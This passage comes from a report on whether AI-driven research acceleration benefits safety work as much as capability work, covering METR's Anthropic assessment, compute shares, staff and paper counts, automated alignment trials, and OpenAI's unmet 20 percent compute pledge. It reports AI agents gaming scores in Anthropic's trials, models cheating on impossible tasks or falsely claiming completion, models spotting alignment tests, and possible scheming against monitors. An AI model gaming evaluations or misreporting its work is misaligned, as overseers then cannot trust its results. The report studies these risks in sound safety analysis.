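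"Well-specified tasks" are tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the result carries over to more complex work. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the automated tests in a popular benchmark. Benchmark scores could therefore rise faster than the models' usefulness to a researcher.

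Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious and writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

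The result still surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but is substantially uncertain about this. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

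Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80 percent is too high because faster researchers need more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour includes the work of AI systems. To double the pace through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, each only has to double. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand compute in this way, since extra ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. Once Tadepalli accounts for such an expansion, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Tadepalli also says that the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

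Whether the extra compute counts as an effect of AI depends on the purpose of the estimate. If Anthropic bought more research chips because Claude had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government that wants to slow capability research, because it can restrict research compute more easily than good ideas.

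The purchase of extra chips matters more to where the gains go than the exact percentage does. Like Jevons's ironmaster, a company that responds to faster research by buying more research compute is not saving effort. It has to decide which teams get the new chips, and the 6 percent figure suggests that most of Anthropic's existing chips go to work it does not count as safety.

### What a capability speed-up means for safety

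METR's headline estimates are about capability and don't cover the size of Anthropic's safety teams or how much faster those teams work with AI. A company could double its pace of capability progress while the share of its work that goes to safety grows, shrinks or stays the same.

The estimates indicate how much safety output would have to grow to keep up. The table uses METR's central figure and the two values that would not have surprised it. The last column gives the result if safety output rises by half.

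| Pace of capability progress | Safety output needed to keep the old amount of work per capability step | Safety work per step if safety output rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 115% of the old level |
| 2 times | 2 times | 75% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 50% |

Depending on how fast capabilities advance, the same increase in safety output could put safety slightly ahead or halve the amount of safety work done per step of capability progress. Better measurement of capability progress is therefore useful even to people who care only about safety, but the comparison also requires measuring safety output.

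Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, overall capability progress must be, or look set to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to other inputs such as compute. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it.

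Tadepalli's objection applies to the second condition. If growing research compute explains more than half of the acceleration, Anthropic could argue that it has not crossed the threshold, even though capabilities would be improving just as fast and safety researchers would have just as little time to keep up.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That date falls in the week of the compute snapshot, so the 6 percent may describe Anthropic at a time when AI was already speeding up its research considerably.

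### What Anthropic's staff did with the time

Unlike compute records and benchmarks, staff surveys can show what people did with the time they saved. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 employees, and analysed how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were about 50 percent more productive with it. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 percent of their work and been 20 percent more productive.

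They also estimated that about 27 percent of their work with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done. Examples included larger versions of projects, exploratory experiments and useful extras such as interactive dashboards. If Claude was involved in 60 percent of all work and 27 percent of that was new, new work made up about 16 percent of the total.

Survey respondents reported spending a little less time on most kinds of tasks and producing considerably more, which is a rebound. Some of the new work, like the dashboard in METR's example, may be worth very little, so a 16 percent share of new work does not mean 16 percent more progress.

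Anthropic broke down by team what people used Claude Code for. For the team that trains the base models, about 55 percent of use was for building new features, much of which involved running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team stood out for building web pages and other visual interfaces, often to display data, though this was only about 7.5 percent of its use. The security team used Claude Code mainly to understand existing code.

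These figures suggest that each team did more of its own work, as open-source developers did when GitHub gave them a coding assistant. An extra experiment by the training team would usually count as capability research, and a better display of safety data would count as safety research. But the figures only compare kinds of coding within each team. They don't show how many hours each team saved, how much of the new work was safety work, or whether anyone changed teams.

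The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Anthropic also chose some participants partly for convenience, and respondents knew that their answers were not anonymous and that they were rating their employer's product. Anthropic used a later staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) considered the results weak evidence about risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately.

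The 2025 results are also out of date. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. When an agent runs a whole project, a researcher's estimate of the hours it saved is less informative than a record of which projects the company gave its agents.

### Papers

Counts of the whole field include universities and nonprofits and go back further than any company's disclosure. In *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 AI safety articles published from 2017 to 2022. These made up about 2 percent of all AI research articles, and their yearly number grew by 315 percent over the period.

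Safety's share of AI papers probably rose during those years, though from a very low base. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the yearly number of all AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022, a much longer period.

The 2 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because it is a share of articles classified by topic, while Anthropic's figure is a share of compute classified by purpose. The Observatory also defines safety broadly, including topics such as robustness (getting a system to work reliably in unfamiliar conditions). Much of that research makes products better and might fall into the mixed category that Anthropic leaves out. A definition limited to preventing catastrophes would give a much lower share.

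A narrower count covers only papers from leading companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers between January 2022 and July 2024 that were relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They found few or no papers on some subjects, including the safety of many interacting AI systems, and did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study those subjects.

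That finding suggests that the total number of safety papers could rise without more work on neglected subjects. If AI allowed these companies to publish three times as many safety papers, most of the increase could go to subjects that already interest them commercially. The other subjects would remain neglected unless a funder or regulator asked for work on them.

### People and grants

The number of people who work full time on safety has grown, but from a very small base. Using lists of organisations, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research in 2022 and 100 in other safety work, such as policy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese put the 2025 figures at about 600 and 500. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years, or grew about 26 percent a year, while other safety staff grew fivefold.

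Some of this growth may reflect better lists, and each total depends on who is included. An academic who spends one day a week on robustness might appear in a count of papers but not of full-time staff. An engineer who builds tools for a company's safety team might appear in neither.

The safety field, which doubled in three years, also grew more slowly than the largest AI companies. OpenAI went from a few hundred employees to several thousand over roughly the same period. The safety field can therefore grow while its share of the industry shrinks. These figures don't prove that safety's share of researchers fell, because many of the new employees work in sales, support or other jobs outside research.

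Grants are easier to count because many funders publish them. McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, then probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave about $46 million to the field in 2023. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety research, and the British government announced a £15 million fund for alignment research that summer.

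Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, more than a hundred times what Open Philanthropy gave in safety grants in 2023. If a company with that budget devoted 6 percent of it to safety, it would spend $300 million, not counting salaries. Each additional percentage point would add $50 million, slightly more than all of those grants. These figures only illustrate the scale, since OpenAI has not reported what share it spends on safety, but they suggest that the amount of safety research depends more on what a few companies do with their productivity gains than on what donors do with theirs.

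The kind of work money pays for still depends on where it is spent. A grant can fund research that criticises a company or has no commercial use. It can also fund more research than it used to if agents do part of the work, although the charity's accounts would show the same spending.

Most of these counts cover the years before coding agents could run research projects on their own. The Observatory's count of papers ends in 2022, the count of company papers ends in July 2024, the latest estimate of staff dates from 2025, and the grants are from 2023 to 2025. The counts provide a baseline for how safety research grew when people did nearly all of it. To find out what AI changed, someone would have to repeat the counts for 2026 with the same definitions and add the work agents do.

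### Metrics that would show gains reaching safety

When Chan and colleagues proposed their 14 metrics, they noted that nobody knew whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and other teams. They recommended that companies start with evaluations and staff surveys, because these can compare the automation of safety and capability research with little extra work. Trials that compare people working with and without AI take much more effort.

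Several of the metrics could help locate the gains if a company reported them separately for safety and capability:

| Metric | What to compare | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | how well AI performs safety tasks and capability tasks | a high score may not translate into faster work |
| Trials with and without AI | the speed-up on each kind of task | expensive, and researchers may refuse to work without AI |
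| Staff surveys | the speed-up that each team reports | people misjudge their own productivity |
| Researcher time | hours on safety, capability and oversight before and after a new assistant | one activity can serve several purposes |
| Headcount | the number of researchers in each field | misses the work of agents |
| Compute distribution | compute for each field, including its agents | safety experiments often need less compute |

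Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. For example, a steady 6 percent safety share of compute and staff is less reassuring if a survey shows that capability teams work three times as fast as before and safety teams only one and a half times as fast. If AI instead speeds up safety research more than capability research, a company that reports only a falling safety share of compute will look worse than it deserves.

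Chan and colleagues suggest that safety could be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. One difficulty, described in METR's notes from November 2026, is that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an alignment test looks artificial. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found this by comparing 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a rising safety score could mean that models have become better at spotting tests, not that safety research has improved.

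Time records would also show how much of the freed time goes to oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. An hour that a researcher moves from coding to reviewing an agent's work can narrow the gap. If the researcher spends that hour on capability research instead, Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that faster AI progress could increase the need for oversight. The gap would then grow even if oversight stayed the same.

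Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how they distribute compute and what share of their research spending goes to compute and other capital instead of labour, and that governments publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets and still show whether safety's share of compute was rising across the industry. But they would hide differences between companies, so one careful developer could offset several careless ones. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and some uses of compute from public sources, but only the companies can say which projects their agents are working on.

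## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

If AI helps capability research more than safety research, safety falls behind even at a company that keeps the same share of its effort on safety. The earlier worked example used assumed speed-ups of fourfold for capability research and twofold for safety research, but nobody has measured the real ones. A detailed forecast and two trials at Anthropic give some idea of which kind of research gains more.

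### A forecast for ten research areas

The forecast covers the order in which different areas of AI research will start to advance ten times as fast as today because of AI. The forecaster uses two scenarios to show why the order matters. In one, AI transforms capability research in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032, by which time capabilities are far ahead. In the other, safety research speeds up first, and researchers solve its main problems before they urgently need the solutions.

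The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI could speed up the area more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas, and each final score combines the forecaster's judgement with theirs in a ratio of five to three.

| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
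| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | 7.35 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more able than the supervisor) | 4.76 | Later stages of training | 6.21 |
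| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Methods for the first stage of training | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The averages differ by 1.24 points. The next table shows how much each factor contributes to that gap, calculated from the forecaster's scores and weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
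| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies' economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |

AI can speed up capability research more easily than safety research, mainly because capability research gets faster feedback. A capability team can train a model, check its benchmark score and try again, while someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea was any good. Companies also have more reason to automate capability research, and more of it is engineering, which AI does better than coming up with new ideas.

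Safety research has an advantage over capability research because it needs fewer chips. Pretraining research needs so many that it scores lower than three of the five safety areas.

These two large factors nearly cancel out. Leaving out feedback quality would shrink the gap to 0.08 points, while leaving out computing power would widen it to 3.23. The result therefore depends heavily on two weights that the forecaster chose by judgement after about a week's work. The gap would close if the weight on computing power were about 2.2 times as high.

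A gap of 1.24 points also can't be converted into a speed-up, so the forecast supports the direction of the worked example but not its numbers. The forecaster leaves out how easily researchers can split up the work and whether they move between areas. If people left capability research as AI took over their tasks, safety research could gain researchers even while AI helped it less than capability research.

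### Task length and feedback

One reader who commented on the forecast objected to its scores for task length, because the reader expects future AI systems to do well at tasks that take hours and fail at those that take months. To improve a system that already handles week-long tasks, capability researchers have to test it on tasks at least that long, or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Their feedback will therefore get slower as the systems improve.

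The reader argued that safety researchers have always relied on substitute tests. The natural way to test whether a system behaves well only because it lacks power would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. Nobody can run that test, so researchers have developed quicker ones, and AI can already help with those.

The forecaster was willing to defer on task length but asked why capability tasks should take longer. The reader then agreed that the point probably belonged under feedback quality, except in efficiency research and the first stage of training, which have good, quick measures. Even if capability research lost its entire feedback advantage, the averages for safety and capability research would only end up about equal.

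Long tasks can slow safety research too. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when agents work for days. In their experiment, each agent tested roughly 30 methods in up to two days. If a fault took two days to appear, an agent could test only one method in that time. For this reason, they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

Another exchange was about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards its own goals and might sabotage safety research. The reader thought the forecast should treat scheming as uncertain, and that safety research could keep up if it did not happen. The forecaster agreed that a better model would do this, but replied that dropping scheming from the forecast would reduce the gap to about 0.94 points without changing the conclusion.

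### The case for automating safety research

Jan Leike proposed in 2022 that people build an AI system that is good enough at alignment research, and aligned well enough, to help align more capable systems, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that works.

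The proposal relies on two claims. The first is that talent limits alignment research more than ideas do, so automation would let an organisation turn computing power into progress. The second is that people can recognise a good alignment idea more easily than invent one, so they could ask a model for many ideas and pick the best.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the proposal to use AI for safety research in a 2025 essay. He argues that if AI makes capability research very fast while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, the safety researchers will probably run out of time. He also argues that the plan is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, because anyone who could do that could also build an aligned system that does research as well as a top human expert.

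Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results:

- "Number go up" research has a clear score to improve. Much capability research is like this, and so is reducing how often a model flatters its users.
- Ordinary experimental science has no single score, but experiments can prove its predictions wrong. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here, alongside biology and physics.
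- Conceptual research has to rely on thinking and argument. Examples are identifying new threats, judging an alignment proposal before anyone can test it, and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

People have judged experimental science well but conceptual questions poorly, as centuries of disagreement in philosophy suggest. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use large amounts of it to improve methods for checking AI work. Those methods could then help people trust AI with conceptual research.

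Carlsmith takes some comfort in knowing that capability researchers also need ways to check AI's work, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. But the methods may come too late, and a mistake in alignment research could do more harm than one in capability research. He also admits he has no clever answer to the more practical ways the plan could fail, such as too little time, money, computing power or data on what good alignment research looks like.

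Other critics doubt that companies would carry out the plan. AI companies already employ many people who could do safety research but assign most of them to capability research, and they may assign automated researchers the same way. One reply is that assigning a constant 5 percent of AI labour to safety could be enough if that labour becomes more capable as alignment gets harder. That reply works only if AI is about as useful for safety research as for capability research.

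### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In spring 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do alignment research on a problem with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents worked on a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one.

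The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent right if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 percent right after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23 at judging which of two chat responses people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97, and the effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

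The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could combine them and invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Results on new material are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results when researchers applied the two best methods to other subjects:

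| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Computer code | 0.47 | worse than the weak teacher alone |

The 0.47 was still about double the best human score on code. But when Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe it as one that scored 0.78 in the original trial. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it poorly, so some of the agents' methods might still work on a commercial model. But the failure shows that a high score on small models is weak evidence of a useful result.

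The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics questions, one agent ignored the teacher after finding that the most common answer was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but when they blocked one trick, the agents found others.

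People still helped by choosing where the agents started. When each agent got a different, deliberately vague research direction, the group progressed faster and tried a wider range of ideas. Without these separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar methods. Giving them a detailed workflow made them less effective, because it kept them from running a quick check before a full experiment.

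### Ten known faults

The August follow-up, in which agents beat the ideas of experienced researchers on seven faults, tested more thoroughly whether results carry over. An agent's score was the share of the gap between a model's starting behaviour and perfect behaviour that its method closed. Scores were averaged across benchmarks in a way that made the whole score zero if the method failed on any one of them. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

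Results varied a lot by type of failure. In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that the best method closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking and 82 percent for deception, but only 41 percent for power seeking and 26 percent for sycophancy. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

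The methods generalized better than those from the spring. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly reduced the faults in conversations with Petri, a tool that puts a model in difficult situations and grades what it does. Generalization seems to depend on using several benchmarks, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalize.

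A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. This cost about $130 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for a researcher who used all the time allowed. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to other abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception on average, compared with 20 percent for human ideas, but that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

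Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what Leike proposed. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released.

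This is the most promising result for automated safety research so far, because it involved a commercial model and a weaker system improving a stronger one. But the 65 percent figure comes from Petri, which the agent also used to choose its data, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through the long training on other tasks that commercial models go through.

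Both trials used problems with a score because agents need one to work towards. They show that AI can make this kind of safety research much cheaper, but not that it helps safety research more than capability research. The same agents could work towards a capability score, and neither trial included a capability task for comparison. The trials also didn't test AI on faults that nobody has a benchmark for, including those that are very rare or appear only in more capable models.

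### Results that look right but are wrong

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes a scenario by John Wentworth in which a company uses an early, fairly capable AI system to work out how to align superintelligence. The system produces a plausible solution with a hidden flaw. The safety team can't test the solution on a superintelligence without risking disaster, so the company accepts it and keeps building more capable systems. The AI has no hidden goals, but it is better at producing convincing answers than correct ones.

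One reader objected that such a system would be just as bad at capability research, so it could not speed up AI development either. The reply was that researchers can quickly test ideas for improving a model and discard the bad ones, but they may have no quick way to test an idea for keeping a future superintelligence safe. The same unreliable assistant could then be useful for capability research but misleading for safety research.

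*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen even when most individual results are correct. To decide whether a new system is safe, someone has to combine many studies into one judgement. Suppose the odds that a system is not scheming start even, and ten studies each double them. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33 percent.

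AI could make this mistake more likely because copies of one model share training and blind spots. In the August trial, 98 percent of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents can also produce far more studies than people can read closely. If companies train them to win human approval, the remaining errors will be those people tend to miss.

Current models already misbehave more when they cannot do a task properly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of cases. AI may not yet help much to catch such behaviour, since *Aligning Autoresearch* finds that current research agents are not good enough at locating hacks.

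Carlsmith proposes checking the AI doing the research as well as its output, for example by studying how a model behaves on questions with known answers and looking for signs of deception inside it. Much of this is experimental work that agents could help with. Chen and colleagues caught cheating agents with a monitor, but note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well such checks would work against a system that tried harder.

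### Work that has to happen in order

Many AI agents can test many ideas at once, but some research may require each insight to build on the last. One critic of relying on a late burst of safety research gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four strands that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

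If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four strands, which need 25 years. A project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer does more harm than good, because it leaves only 24 years for the strands. The critic thinks studies of how today's models behave are mostly parallel work, while developing the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly sequential.

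AI could shorten the sequential work if it made each step faster instead of only adding more workers. If it made both capability research and the strands of safety research five times as fast, the strands would take 5 years and dangerous AI would be 5.2 years away. The safety research would still finish in time, but with about ten weeks to spare instead of a year. If capability research sped up slightly more than that, the safety research would finish too late.

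Nobody knows how much alignment research is sequential, and the figures in the toy model are invented. The trials don't help much with this question, because trying 150 training methods, as the agents did, is the kind of work that is easiest to split up. Wen and colleagues suggest that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of good judgement about which ideas to pursue. That could work for training methods but might not help with a theory that nobody can test until it is nearly complete.

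### What safety researchers turn to, and who else benefits

The trials also suggest how AI changes the work left for people. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Chen and colleagues similarly describe people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods. The forecaster recommends much the same, and also recommends writing detailed project proposals for agents to carry out and giving safety researchers early access to new models.

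Wen and colleagues hope that agents will free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier problems that need human judgement, but they did not record how anyone used the saved time. Designing evaluations could easily take it up instead.

Some safety researchers are building training data to make models better at philosophy and other conceptual reasoning, so that AI can help with the parts of alignment research it now does badly. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues that safety and capability researchers share an interest in models that reason well and have well-calibrated confidence.

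Improving these skills is risky because capability research needs them too. A model that reasons better about unclear questions could also be better at choosing experiments or inventing a new model design. Techniques may also spread beyond their first use. For example, asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped lead to the reasoning models that companies now train. If the work brings dangerous systems closer, people whose projects AI can't speed up much, such as those trying to get a law passed, will have less time to finish them.

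Supporters reply that training on one subject often improves others only a little. Data on moral philosophy, for example, should improve moral philosophy more than chip efficiency. They also argue that companies spend so much on general capabilities that a small safety group would add almost nothing to them, while few people are working on philosophical reasoning. But if a small group can make rapid progress because companies have neglected the area, companies may copy its methods once they see them work.

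According to a comment on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, safety researchers gain nothing from a project that brings helpful and dangerous abilities forward by one day each, because they could have waited a day for the better tool. On this view, a project is worthwhile only if it makes AI useful for safety research earlier without removing one of the main obstacles to more dangerous systems. Building an evaluation for deception probably meets this condition more easily than improving a model's general reasoning, although a company could also use the evaluation to make a better product.

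## Promises and proposals to reserve a share for safety

Safety researchers can use AI agents only if they get the computing power to run them. A company can promise to reserve a fixed share of its compute for safety, and a government can require companies to reserve one. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023. People familiar with the team that expected to use the compute say the team never received it, while OpenAI says it is keeping the promise.

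### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute, a plan that resembled Leike's proposal of the year before. OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" on the problem, spread over four years.

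This wording promises a fixed amount of compute, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the share shrinks as the company buys more chips. It also sets no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The table shows two of these readings for a company that starts with 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year.

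| Year | Total compute | Safety's share at 20 units a year | Safety's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. Its compute came out of a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between revisions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. A first-year share that small is consistent with the promise only if most of the compute was due at the end, and the team did not last that long.

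Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. In December 2023 the team had published research on weak models supervising stronger ones, the problem Anthropic later gave its agents. One source said, however, that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

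Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to get compute for the team. If so, the team's compute depended more on his influence than on the public promise.

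In a 2024 letter about OpenAI's safety policies, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, five senators asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. It also said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

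The original 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it made the promise specifically for superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. The promise is much easier to keep if OpenAI now counts safety work on current products toward it. The four years run until July 2027, and the company does not appear to have published figures showing how much it has delivered.

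If safety is defined loosely, a company could meet such a quota without doing any new research. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reports a figure that happens to match the pledge. That compute is used to watch models while they run, as are the classifiers that Anthropic left out of its 6 percent.

### Plans to turn AI labour to safety later

Cotra described a different kind of promise in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI to make AI safe. Cotra expects that the time between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful systems could be a year or less. In that time, companies would have to move enormous amounts of AI labour from capability research to alignment, to defences against biological and cyber attacks,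 and to helping political institutions adapt.

Cotra thinks the basic idea is sound. Police use cars and computers to fight crimes that cars and computers made possible, and each generation of AI could similarly help control the next. But the companies might not follow through. Wiblin notes in a summary of the interview that none of them had said what fraction of AI labour it would redirect.

The missing number matters because a company gives up more capability research by moving agents to safety work as the critical period approaches. If it moves a thousand agents today, it loses their capability research at today's pace. If it waits until agents can do the whole job, it loses far more, at a time when its rivals are most dangerous. If the company set a number and a starting condition in advance, outsiders could at least see whether it had backed out. Cotra wants companies to report their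 best internal benchmark scores every three months, and would like to know what fraction of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed. Either measure could serve as the starting condition.

No large developer appears to have made such a commitment since. On 19 November 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong was still asking for one (ptd, 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*). According to Gan, Dario Amodei argued in 2026 for spending the time that slower development buys on safety research. How much that achieves depends on how many people and chips work on safety during that time. A safety team that produces 6 units of work a year would produce 3 units in a six-month delay, or 9 if the company also tripled the team's output.

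### Audited disclosures and a cap on capability research

In the most detailed proposal of 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. Companies would first have to show how they use their chips. Each company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit.

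The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. An independent auditor would check the report. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing it first in the safety framework that California law already requires, then moving as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel where misreporting brings real liability.

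Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company moves compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
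| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
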